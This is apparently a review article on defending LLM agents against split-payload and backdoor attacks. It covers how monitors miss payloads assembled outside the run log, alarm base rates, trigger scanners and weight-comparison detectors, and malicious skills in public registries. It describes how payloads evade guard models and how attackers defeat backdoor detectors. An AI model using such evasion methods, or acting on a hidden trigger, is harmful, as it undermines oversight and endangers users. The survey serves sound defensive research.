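A whole-run check can only cover what is in its log, and attackers can assemble the payload outside that log. In the version of Collaborative Shadows that Fernandez Arias and colleagues built, the defender receives every thought, action and tool result from every agent, but no record of the assembly, which happens after the run. A check on the log can find fragments of the payload but cannot confirm that anyone put them together.

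Other attacks leave different gaps in what a check can see. SkillTrojan assembles its payload inside a script, and DemonAgent hid even the fragments from its auditor. BadSkill has no fragments to assemble, but its decision can also go unseen because the log need not include the classifier's score or the branch the skill took.

The gap is less serious in the Collaborative Shadows setup because all the fragments pass through the log before assembly starts. A defender who notices one can stop the run and keep the agents' memory from reaching the assembler, but only if a trusted part of the system controls what happens after the run. Fernandez Arias and colleagues point out that the defender would lose this time to react if the fragments reassembled and executed themselves out of sight, with no separate step to block.

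## How well does monitoring the whole run work?

Fernandez Arias and colleagues ran the most detailed test so far of monitoring against a split payload. Using their rebuilt version of Collaborative Shadows, they measured how early a detector could raise an alarm and how often it raised false alarms.

### The rebuilt attack succeeded less often

The manager agent in their version has three sub-agents that work in parallel. The sub-agents query a database of employees, projects and salaries in one tool environment, and call weather, news and geography services in the other. Four poisoned tool calls each add one encrypted fragment, and the payload executes only if the assembler finds all four fragments after the run.

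Five open models ran 100 tasks in each environment, once with clean tools and once with poisoned ones. With some extra runs, this produced 2,082 logs averaging 14 steps each.

| What happened in the run | Runs | The study's label |
|---|---|---|
| No fragment appeared | 1,101 | Safe |
| Fragments appeared, but the payload did not run | 553 | Safe |
| The payload ran | 428 | Unsafe |

The payload ran in 43.6% of the 981 runs with fragments, compared with 95% to 100% in the original attack's main tests. The rebuilt version has its own code and tools, and its sub-agents work in parallel instead of one after another. The study doesn't separate the effects of these differences. The next table gives success rates as percentages of runs with fragments.

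| Model | Online services | Database | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 62.7 | 80.0 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | 54.0 | 70.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 84.0 | 19.0 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 35.0 | 5.0 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 22.0 | 7.0 | 14.5 |

The 4-billion-parameter model was the most vulnerable of the five in one environment and fairly resistant in the other. An attacker who can't test the attack on the victim's own setup would have trouble predicting whether it will work.

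### Early alarms and their cost

The main detector combines many small decision trees. It uses 22 statistics about the text of the run so far, such as how random the characters look. After each step, it re-estimates the probability that the run is unsafe and raises an alarm if the estimate crosses a threshold. The team set the threshold to allow false alarms on about 1% of the runs without fragments.

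This detector flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, with a median of twelve steps left in the run. Almost none of the alarms came before the first fragment appeared, so the detector reacts to fragments and can't predict an attack.

The early alarms depended on how the team trained the detector. They had trained an earlier version on complete runs and then used it on unfinished ones. It still flagged 99.1% of the attacks, but typically at step 8, with five steps left. Training on unfinished runs of every length moved the typical alarm to the first step.

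The false-alarm rate was 1.1% on runs without fragments and 27.6% on all safe runs. The gap comes from the 553 runs in which fragments appeared but the payload never ran. The two rates imply that the detector flagged about 80% of those runs. The study counts these flags as false alarms because it labels runs by outcome, but the tools were poisoned, and an operator would want to know. The 1.1% rate is therefore the better estimate of how often the detector would waste an operator's time.

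A stricter threshold reduces the alarms on failed attacks but makes the detector raise alarms later. For the version trained on complete runs, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut these alarms from 30.7% to 7.1%. The detector also flagged fewer successful attacks, 86.0% instead of 99.1%, and a median of only three steps remained after the alarm.

### A per-step detector often did as well

The 99.5% result seems to support the usual argument that a defender has to monitor the whole run to catch a split payload. To test this, the team built a second detector that receives only the current tool result. They also tried both detectors on the version of the logs with the fragments rewritten as ordinary English words. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks each detector flagged, at a false-alarm rate of about 1% on runs without fragments.

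| What the detector receives | Can it use the length of results? | Encrypted fragments | Fragments as words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run so far | Yes | 99.3 | 65.2 |
| The run so far | No | 99.5 | 44.4 |
| The current result | Yes | 100 | 77.8 |
| The current result | No | 93.7 | 30.4 |

Including the earlier steps did little to improve detection of encrypted fragments, because each one is conspicuous by itself. When the fragments were disguised as words, the per-step detector did better than the whole-run detector as long as it could use the length of the results, because the disguised fragments made them longer.

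The whole-run detector led only when neither detector could use length, by 44.4% to 30.4%. In that comparison, it did better with all five models in the database environment but worse with four of the five when the agents used online services.

The whole-run check may have performed weakly because it summarises all the steps so far, so one unusually long result counts for less among several normal ones. It also does little to connect the fragments, so the comparison doesn't rule out a larger benefit from a whole-run check designed to do that. The study gives one hint that connecting them could help. The disguised fragments reused words that were rare in normal tool output, and when length was unavailable, this overlap became the most important clue for one of the classifiers. By itself, the overlap was too weak to make the detector work in a new tool environment.

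### Moving a detector to new tools

A defender would normally train a detector on some tools and use it on others. Fernandez Arias and colleagues tested this case by training on one environment and evaluating on the other. They also fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model to read the text of the runs directly. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that catches no attacks scores 0.

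| Detector | Fragments | Trained and tested on both | Services to database | Database to services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, without length | Encrypted | 0.886 | 0.000 | 0.647 |
| Fine-tuned language model | Encrypted | 0.905 | 0.531 | 0.639 |
| Decision trees, with length | Words | 0.920 | 0.829 | 0.690 |
| Decision trees, without length | Words | 0.861 | 0.026 | 0.663 |
| Fine-tuned language model | Words | 0.895 | 0.457 | 0.247 |

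The decision trees' scores on disguised fragments come from a balanced subset of 600 runs, so they are not directly comparable with the language model's scores in the last row.

The decision-tree detector still worked on new tasks when the tools were familiar, scoring 0.891 on encrypted fragments across 300 runs. The earlier failure came from unfamiliar tools, whose normal output looks different.

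Despite its score of 0.000, the detector still tended to rank attacks above safe runs. Given a random attack and a random safe run from the database environment, it scores the attack higher 86.4% of the time. The threshold was wrong for database output. A defender could set a new one using only harmless runs from their own system. That should help, but a detector that ranks 86.4% of pairs correctly can still make many errors when the false-alarm rate has to be low.

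The language model performed better than the decision trees in the move from services to the database, but slightly worse on encrypted fragments in the opposite direction. It took almost five hours to train on one data-centre graphics processor, whereas the decision trees took seconds.

Many defenders have plenty of clean runs but no recorded attacks, so a detector that learns only from clean runs would be more convenient. The team tried three standard detectors of this kind, and none worked well. When trained on the online services and tested on the database, all three tended to rate attacked runs as more normal than safe ones. The detectors averaged their statistics over the whole run, which diluted the traces the fragments left in a few steps.

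### Why a monitor that looks for bad behaviour doesn't find any

Several companies and laboratories offer ready-trained guard models for agents. One of these, AgentDoG from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reads a complete run and labels it safe or unsafe. *AgentDoG* (2026) reports 92.8% accuracy for the best version on its own benchmark of 500 runs, half of them unsafe. When the team tested AgentDoG on the Collaborative Shadows runs, its accuracy was 25.9%. Labeling every run safe would have been 79.4% accurate, because that share of the runs was safe.

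Accuracy is a poor measure here because a monitor that always answers "safe" catches no attacks. AgentDoG flagged 93.2% of the successful attacks but also about 91% of the safe runs (calculated from the published figures), so an alarm was almost no evidence of an attack. The study's strict labels can't explain the false alarms, because even if AgentDoG had flagged all 981 runs with fragments, it must also have flagged at least 84% of the runs without any.

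In this attack, the agents do nothing wrong. An agent asks for a list of salaries, receives the correct list with some meaningless text attached, ignores the text and continues. Its reasoning and calls are the same as in a clean run, and the harm happens later, outside the log.

AgentDoG's makers trained it to recognise something else. They kept an unsafe example only if the agent visibly went wrong after the risk appeared, for instance by following a planted instruction, trusting contaminated information or misusing a tool. Their definition of an unsafe run has the same emphasis. If tᵢ is step i of a run with n steps, then

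the run is unsafe if and only if Unsafe(tᵢ) is true for at least one i from 1 to n.

A split payload is designed so that no step meets this condition. AgentDoG receives the whole run but uses it to look for a bad step.

This explains why AgentDoG couldn't tell the runs apart, but not why it flagged nearly all of them instead of nearly none. It may raise too many alarms on runs unlike its training data. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested AgentDoG on five other collections of agent runs, and it flagged 58.7% of the safe ones. A successor, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), also judges complete runs.

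Two general language models, prompted without special training, also failed on the Collaborative Shadows runs. Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, flagged 1.2% of the attacks. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion, flagged 56.3% of the attacks and a slightly larger share of the safe runs. Both models are small, and a stronger one might have noticed the odd text.

### Other monitors from 2026

Hu and Wang gave a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all the disguised fragments from each run and asked it directly whether they contained a hidden payload. It answered yes for 76% of 50 attacked runs and 34% of 50 harmless ones. That is much better than chance, but a monitor that stops about a third of harmless runs is hard to use.

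To confirm the suspicion, the team then asked the model to reconstruct the payload, and a second program checked whether the result looked like code. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this blocked only 6 of the 50 attacks, partly because the model also produced code-like reconstructions for harmless runs. A set of standard decoders blocked none. A detector trained to recognize malicious instructions blocked 10 when given the complete run.

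In another of their experiments, a whole-run monitor learned only from harmless runs and looked for signs of program code across all the fragments together. It rated an attack as more suspicious than a harmless run 87.4% of the time, even with kinds of fragments that were new to it. But it caught only 25% of the attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, and only 6% at a 1% rate. When the harmless runs contained real code, as a coding agent's would, the monitor usually rated them as more suspicious than the attacks.

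Most other monitors from this year instead target agents whose own actions become harmful. The StepSafe monitor judges each action before the agent carries it out, using the task and the earlier steps as context, and can let the action proceed, stop it or ask a question. Gu and colleagues trained it with labels that mark the step where a risk first becomes visible and the last step at which someone can still prevent the harm, so that it learns when to step in as well as whether to. On five benchmarks with 4,033 runs in total, the larger version failed to step in on time in 21.7% of the unsafe runs and flagged 25.2% of the safe ones. AgentDoG missed only 8.2% of the unsafe runs in the same comparison, but it raised many false alarms.

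TACIT, the monitor in Jiao and Anderson's *Agent Safety from Within* (2026), passes the complete run through a language model and classifies the model's internal numbers instead of relying on a guard model's written verdict. Jiao and Anderson had found that guard models' verdicts were no better than chance on pairs of runs that differed only in the description of the tool being used, although the difference was detectable inside the same models. TACIT's macro-F1 averaged 86.2 across six benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for AgentDoG. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe runs, here on a scale of 0 to 100. When Jiao and Anderson left the tested benchmark out of the training data, TACIT's score fell to 65.7, and AgentDoG scored 61.1. Most of TACIT's advantage depended on training with similar runs, much as the detectors for Collaborative Shadows depended on familiar tools.

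The monitor in *NEXUS* (2026) adds a memory of earlier events in a session. In one example, the agent reads a sensitive file, summarises it, and then sends the contents to an outside address. The monitor keeps a list of sensitive items the agent has encountered and flags the call that sends the contents because it contains one of them. On a benchmark of 120 sessions, adding this memory raised the share of critical turns the monitor caught from 0% to 100%.

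That result is so clear partly because the monitor's rules match the benchmark's categories. The monitor has a rule for data that leaks over several steps and a counter for repeated unsafe attempts, and the benchmark tests both. The approach also needs to recognise the sensitive item when it reappears, so such a rule can't match an encrypted fragment.

| Monitor | What it judges | Result | Did the test include a split payload? |
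|---|---|---|---|
| Three ways of examining all fragments, Hu and Wang | All disguised fragments of a run | Blocked 0, 6 and 10 of 50 attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate | Yes |
| StepSafe, larger version, Gu and colleagues | Each action, with the earlier steps | Too late or silent in 21.7% of unsafe runs; flagged 25.2% of safe runs | No |
| TACIT, Jiao and Anderson | The complete run | Macro-F1 of 86.2, or 65.7 on benchmarks left out of training | No |
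| Session memory, *NEXUS* | Each turn, with a record of the session | Caught every critical turn in 120 sessions | No, the harmful action was spread over several turns but not hidden |

*Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) studies agents that work in repeated loops and keep data between them. It includes a case in which a payload comes together over several loops, but it doesn't claim that this case is invisible to an ordinary monitor, because the fragments may become visible again when the agent recalls them.

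### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

In the Collaborative Shadows logs, about one run in five was a successful attack. Attacks would presumably be much rarer in real systems, so a monitor with the same error rates would have a larger share of false alarms among its alerts.

Suppose an operator handles a million runs and 100 of them, or one in 10,000, contain an attack. A detector that catches 99.5% of attacks and has a 1% false-alarm rate would flag nearly all 100 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless runs, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

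In general, if π is the share of runs with an attack, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

When attacks are rare, raising d hardly helps, because d is already close to its maximum of 1. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more, but it would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real. The study of Collaborative Shadows couldn't have demonstrated a rate that low, since a single false alarm among its 1,101 runs without fragments is already 0.09%. The smaller version of StepSafe flagged 20% of safe runs in its tests, which would mean about 200,000 false alarms in the example.

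An operator can run a second check on the flagged runs only. If this check catches all the attacks, has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and makes its errors independently of the detector, about 100 false alarms remain alongside the 100 true alarms. Independence is difficult to achieve because two detectors that both react to unusually long results will tend to make the same mistakes.

Operators can also count alarms by tool. A poisoned tool that many people use should cause alarms in many runs, while accidental alarms should be spread across more tools. The count would not distinguish a poisoned tool from a harmless one that always returns random-looking text, but a person could examine the few tools with the most alarms.

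### When an alarm comes early enough

An alarm prevents harm only if something stops the attack before what Gu and colleagues call the last preventable step. That step comes earlier or later depending on how the attack assembles its payload.

In the rebuilt Collaborative Shadows, any alarm during the run is early enough if a trusted part of the system can still block the assembly afterwards. The attacker in the study controls some of the tools and the assembling program, but not the monitor or the mechanism that stops the run. If the attacker also controlled either of these, the twelve remaining steps would not help.

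SkillTrojan leaves less time to detect the attack because its last script assembles and runs the payload during the run. A result from Fernandez Arias and colleagues suggests how much this could matter. With fragments disguised as words and no information about length, the detector trained on complete runs flagged 98.6% of the attacks before the run ended, at a fixed threshold of 0.5, but only 22.3% before the fourth fragment had arrived. If the payload had run as soon as it was complete, more than three quarters of the attacks would have succeeded. The fine-tuned language model was much faster on the same logs, typically raising its first alarm at step 2.

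The whole BadSkill attack happens within a single call, so a monitor would have to stop that call before it starts, when the log contains only an ordinary request.

The response also has to be fast. The study measures the remaining time in steps, not seconds, and twelve steps may not take long with three sub-agents working at once. A person is unlikely to review an alarm in that time, so the system would have to stop the run automatically or, where assembly comes after the run, hold back the agents' memory until someone reviews it. In the example with a million runs, an automatic stop would interrupt about 10,000 harmless runs to prevent 100 attacks. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage an attack could do and how easily a user can repeat an interrupted task.

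Finally, the monitor has to follow the fragments for as long as they exist. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) notes that a file, a database entry or a scheduled job can carry data from one session to the next, often without a record of its origin. A monitor that starts afresh with each session would receive the fragments separately, much as a per-step check does within a single run.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that groups related requests across sessions and user accounts. Six people attacked successive versions of it over two months. The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which they divided a harmful task into a sequence of smaller ones, and 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which they tried to contaminate the monitor's own context. A monitor can still read and compare divided requests, but encrypted fragments from different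 sessions would be harder to link because their contents don't show that they belong together.

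## Can a backdoor be found in a model's weights, or removed?

A monitor can act only while an agent is running, but a defender who has the model's weights can look for a backdoor before anyone uses the model, or train the model further to try to erase it. Depending on the method, the defender may also need the base model, clean data or some idea of what the backdoor does.

### Searching for an input that acts as a trigger

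The most direct way to find a backdoor is to try inputs until one changes the model's behaviour. A language model accepts too many phrases to try them all, so the defender must first narrow the candidates.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, do this with text from the model itself. The team, which works at Microsoft, found that poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples and often reproduce them when they write without a request. Its scanner has four steps:

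1. Give the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next word.
2. Find the pieces of text that recur most often in the outputs.
3. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and measure three signs of a trigger: the model largely ignores the piece while it processes the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes unlikely. Keep the ten best candidates.
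4. Compare the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flag the model if a candidate changes them enough.

The defender needs the weights and has to run the model, but doesn't need the base model, the training data or the trigger. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with a backdoor that produces one fixed sentence, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have a 5% chance of flagging none.

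The scanner also found a working trigger in five of six models that write insecure code when triggered. For this test, the fourth step counted security flaws in the code. The team says the method requires no knowledge of the payload. That is true of the first three steps, but for the fourth the team chose a measure that suited each payload. A backdoor that makes an agent call the wrong tool would need a different measure, and the team didn't test any agents.

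The scanner also depends on a trigger phrase that recurs in the training data. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested the released scanner on 18 models poisoned to produce biased content for a whole type of task, with no trigger phrase. The scanner flagged none, although fragments of the biased content appeared in the text from all 18. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates when a request expresses an obsession with a series of novels. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a request related to the backdoor. That experiment used simpler sampling than the scanner, so it tests the idea of memorisation and not the scanner's complete method.

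*ToxScreen* tests a cruder search on a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the model's weights and knows what the payload does, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model. The search inserts each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 test prompts and counts how often the payload appears. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Three methods that use the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found it.

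The researchers made the token search easier by putting the trigger on the candidate list and inserting the candidates where the trigger had been during training. In some models, ranking first was also weak evidence that a token was the trigger. In one model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens also changed "unsafe" to "safe".

Pallakonda and colleagues suggested that a drop in the TruthfulQA score could be a warning sign. In ToxScreen's experiments, the scores of backdoored models differed by up to 10% from those of models fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. Scores were lower with backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests and higher with those that change its tone. An unusually high or low score could therefore be a clue, but only for a defender who has a clean version of the model to compare with, which ToxScreen's defender does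 not.

### Comparing the weights with those of a clean model

Khilar's method looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. If training taught a model to react to a certain word, the matrices that first process this word should have changed in a way that affects it more than other words. The method works as follows:

1. In the early layers, take each weight matrix that receives a token's representation and subtract the same matrix of a clean fine-tuned model. Call the difference ΔW.
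2. Run the trusted base model to find the vector x(k) that each token k in the vocabulary has become by the time it reaches that layer.
3. Compute how strongly the difference acts on each token: σ(k) is the average length of ΔW·x(k) over the matrices in one part of a layer.
4. Do the same for pairs of clean fine-tuned models. This gives a normal mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) for each token, and the token's score is z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).
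5. Take each token's highest score over all the places examined, discard punctuation and very short fragments, and report the top token.

The fourth step is needed because fine-tuned versions of one base model all tend to emphasise the same tokens. The raw values σ(k) of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. For three triggers, Khilar ran the method with and without this step, and it found all three with the step and none without it.

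The defender needs the suspect model's weights, the base model and about six clean versions of the base model, which can be fine-tuned on a different task. Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers. The method's top token was part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Khilar trained several models for each phrase, so the 14 models cover only six phrases. The method also succeeded on all six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar left out of the count because they had learned their ordinary task poorly.

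The same scores can show whether a model has a backdoor at all. The defender flags a model if its top score is higher than any from a set of clean models. At first this test flagged two of six other clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate than the rest. After Khilar rescaled the weight differences to a common size, the test flagged none of the six and still flagged every backdoored model. But six models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because even if the true rate were one in three, there would be a 9% chance of seeing no false alarms.

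Khilar then tried to defeat the method:

- The attacker leaves the earliest layers unchanged. The method still found 12 of 14 triggers, because the trace moved to later layers that it also examined.
- The attacker keeps the backdoor out of all the examined layers and disguises the fact that they are unchanged. The method found 0 of 16 triggers. One disguise destroyed the backdoor in half of the models, but another had no such cost.
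- The attacker knows the formula and trains the model to keep the trigger's score low. The method found neither of two triggers at any of four settings, while the attack success rate stayed at 100% and clean accuracy at 88%.

The last attack is the most serious because it has no downside for the attacker. Even under this attack, the trigger ranked first in at least one place in each of the eight models. A report listing the top candidate from each place, about ten tokens in all, would have included the trigger, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms such a report would cause.

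Finding the trigger also doesn't show where the backdoor is. When Khilar restored every examined weight to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, so a defender can't remove the backdoor by undoing the changes that revealed it.

All of the models had a poison rate of 12.5%, far above the 1% that was enough for some of the agent attacks, and none had more than half a billion parameters. Work on adapters suggests that size matters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that people share instead of a complete fine-tuned model. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced a classifier that is trained on clean and poisoned adapters and then needs only the weights of a new adapter to classify it. According to the paper's conclusion, the classifier transfers to other adapter types and attacks. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) instead uses statistics about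 the structure of the change an adapter makes to the model's weights.

No published study seems to have tested PEFTGuard on current models. Khilar cites a 2026 study of another weight-based detector, whose AUC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random poisoned adapter as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Khilar also quotes the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, which says that weight analysis works best on smaller models with clean reference models and gets much worse on large, complex ones.

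### Reading the model's internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. A defender can record them and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the state that precedes harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. Some were trained on general pairs of contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger.

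Detecting a backdoor with a probe requires the weights, some contrasting examples, and an input that activates the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect a defender to have such inputs. A probe is therefore more useful as a monitor on a running model than as a test of a downloaded file. Attention patterns have the same limitation. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, concentrate attention on the trigger, but only when the input contains it.

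*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines backdoors that make models with 1 and 8 billion parameters continue English text in French or German. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many separate features. These features distinguished prompts containing the trigger from others almost perfectly. The features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, but switching off certain others suppressed it. The study explains how a backdoor works, but the researchers already knew the triggers, so it doesn't show that a defender could discover an unknown backdoor.

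Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the situation, such as a particular year, that triggers a harmful action the defender already knows about. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Results also vary with the data used to define normal behaviour. Watch the Weights flagged 56% to 100% of triggered prompts with at most 1% false alarms in its original tests, according to Khilar, but it flagged nearly every harmless task in Boisvert and colleagues' tests.

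### Training the backdoor away

Further training on clean data does little to remove a backdoor, as the tests on agents showed. In Khilar's models, one pass through clean data left the attack success rate at 99%. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) proposes that the defender add a second, known backdoor and then train the model to behave normally when the added backdoor's trigger appears. The idea is that the two backdoors come to share an internal representation, so removing one also removes the other. The paper reports that this lowered the average attack success rate to 4.41%.

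Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on tool-calling agents in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. The original triggers were a place, a range of network addresses, a language or a formal writing style. The payloads included deleting files and transferring money. Most of the backdoors worked nearly every time when triggered and almost never otherwise. The defender had the weights and could create training data, but knew neither the trigger nor the payload.

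In the first stage, the defender trains the model to connect a new trigger with a new action. In 15 of 115 experiments, this second backdoor did not install properly. The other 100 ended as follows.

| The original backdoor after the first stage | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Redirected: the model still recognises the trigger but no longer takes the original action | 19 |
| Weakened | 10 |
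| Still working | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 redirected cases, the original trigger set off the defender's action at least half the time. In the experiments, that action came from the same list of harmful actions, so a real defender would do better to choose a harmless one.

In the second stage, the defender trains the model on examples that pair the new trigger with normal behaviour. After this stage, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Training the model simply to complete the user's task worked better (21 of 22 runs) than training it to mention the trigger and refuse the harmful action (14 of 18). But a disproportionate number of these runs involved backdoors that no longer worked fully after the first stage, so the defence could succeed less often against the most persistent ones.

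Some traces of the backdoor remained even when the model behaved normally. Huang and colleagues found that the middle layers of one treated model still favoured words related to the original trigger. They did not test whether an attacker could use such traces to restore the backdoor.

An attacker can also install several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four backdoors, the first stage erased only 28 of 78 (36%), but the second stage brought the attack success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. In a separate test, a defender who knew one of the triggers and trained directly against it disabled the other backdoors in 52 of 60 cases (87%).

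Whether a backdoor survived also depended on how the attacker produced the poisoned runs. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived the first stage and rebuilt them with runs from a different teacher model, and four were erased. The 56% figure may therefore not hold for attackers who prepare their data differently. The study also covers only one model and one test environment.

A larger problem in practice is that the defender can't check whether the backdoor is gone. The researchers could measure what was left of it because they knew the original trigger. Someone who treats a downloaded model doesn't have the trigger, so they know only that the method often works.

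Pruning, which deletes parts of the network, does more damage to a model's general abilities. In *ToxScreen*'s tests, removing half of the attention heads or half of the feed-forward layers cut the success rate of backdoors that suppress refusals from about 21% to 10% or 7%, but lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. For backdoors that change a model's tone, removing 90% of the network raised the backdoors' success rate to between 61% and 81%, while general knowledge fell to the level of guessing. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also mentions targeted latent adversarial training, which improved the removal of backdoors whose triggers were unknown in the models tested.

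A simpler option for a defender who has found the trigger is to delete it from each prompt. In six of Khilar's models, deleting the recovered token lowered the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% without reducing clean accuracy. Editing the weights to ignore the token lowered it to 10%. Deletion works when the trigger is a rare phrase, but a BadSkill trigger is made up of ordinary settings, and deleting those would break the skill for everyone who uses them.

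### Would these methods find BadSkill's trigger?

There seems to be no published test of any of these methods on a small classifier whose trigger is a combination of ordinary parameter values. The table lists the closest tests.

| Method | What the defender needs | Closest test to BadSkill |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner, Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights | Fixed phrases in models that write text |
| Token search, *ToxScreen* | Weights, test prompts, knowledge of the payload | Single-token triggers in models that label prompts as safe or unsafe |
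| Weight comparison, Khilar | Weights, base model, about six clean fine-tuned models | Two-word phrases in small question-answering models |
| Adding and removing a known backdoor, Huang and colleagues | Weights, self-made training data | Single conditions in an agent's driving model |

*Lethe* (2025), which proposes another way to clean backdoored language models, describes triggers with several parts that must all be present, and notes that this makes accidental activation much rarer. Kaneko's search found triggers made of several strings, but in large language models.

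This paragraph is inference. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner probably can't run on a BadSkill classifier, because its first step needs a model that writes text and the classifier only returns a score. Even if the classifier could write, two settings from separate fields might not appear together as a recurring phrase. A token search that tries one candidate at a time would also fail, because neither setting does anything alone. Trying every pair from ToxScreen's list would mean testing 576 million candidates.

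Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words can do so too. A search can therefore succeed without the exact phrase. This is less likely with BadSkill because its training included near misses.

Khilar's method has a better chance of working on BadSkill. BadSkill's smallest model is the same size as Khilar's Qwen model. Khilar's training data also included decoys, phrases that contained only one of the two trigger words and led to the correct answer, so the model had to learn that both words were necessary. But Khilar's trigger words were rare and adjacent. BadSkill's trigger values also occur in ordinary requests, and its classifier has to process every setting to make its decision. The top token might therefore be a harmless setting,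 or the trigger might not stand out at all.

For this kind of classifier, a simple search may work better than any of the published methods. The skill's script shows which parameters the classifier receives and which score leads to the second branch. A defender can separate the classifier from the skill, feed it every combination of settings and look for high scores, without running the payload. This is practical only when there are few combinations.

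### Payloads in tool code

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes between tampering with a model's weights and tampering with the code around them. SkillTrojan tampers only with the code. Installing the skill leaves the weights of the agent's model unchanged (ΔW = 0), so any test that uses only the weights must return the same result before and after installation.

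Reading the model's activations during a run gives slightly more information, because the skill's altered instructions enter the model's context and affect what it computes. But the payload runs in a script outside the model, so the activations need not reflect what it does.

Inspecting a BadSkill package means checking both its code and the weights of its classifier, not the weights of the model that drives the agent. For tampered code, Microsoft recommends conventional software security and malware scanning as the first line of defence.

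## What do scanners and sandboxes catch in published skills?

The malicious skills researchers have found in public registries are cruder than BadSkill or SkillTrojan. Most use readable instructions and ordinary code to steal passwords and keys or install malware.

### What researchers found in the registries

The best-known case is ClawHavoc, a campaign on OpenClaw's registry ClawHub. According to The Hacker News (2026), Koi Security audited 2,857 skills there and found that 341 were malicious. Of these, 335 included instructions to install a fake prerequisite, which led to Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. In its report *ClawHavoc*, the Chinese security company Antiy later counted at least 1,184 malicious packages. ClawHub still had 3,498 skills after a large round of removals.

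The attackers registered as developers and hid their instructions in legitimate-looking documentation, according to SC Media's *Massive OpenClaw supply chain attack floods OpenClaw with malicious skills*. They also lured users into running harmful commands. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* attributes the packages to 12 accounts, one of which uploaded 677. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish.

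The number of malicious skills overstates the number of different attacks. In *MALSKILLS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recovered 597 malicious skills from publicly reported incidents on ClawHub, but only 100 remained after they removed identical copies.

Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces for *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026). Their detector uses a small language model to find the passages it attends to most strongly as instructions, and a larger model then judges the top five. Two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills. They confirmed 131 as malicious, classed 80 as security-testing tools and 27 as false alarms, and left 121 disputed. Among the malicious skills, 49 were openly malicious, often by name, and 82 posed as ordinary tools.

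The paper's 83% precision figure excludes the disputed skills and the testing tools. The reviewers confirmed 131 of all 359 flagged skills (36%) as malicious. That total is a minimum, because the detector caught only 11 of 21 malicious skills in a laboratory test with similar settings.

Of the 82 disguised skills, 35 stole credentials, 34 installed malware, and the other 13 did things like copying the user's conversations or turning off safety controls. One of the skills that stole credentials offered to prepare a software project for deployment and sent the attacker every file that might contain a password or key.

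In a separate scan, Wang and colleagues confirmed 400 malicious skills. Neither study lists poisoned weights or a payload split across calls among the attacks it found. Encryption, which SkillTrojan also uses to hide its payload, has appeared in practice. VPN Central reproduces an image from Antiy's analysis that shows encrypted data with the code to decrypt it.

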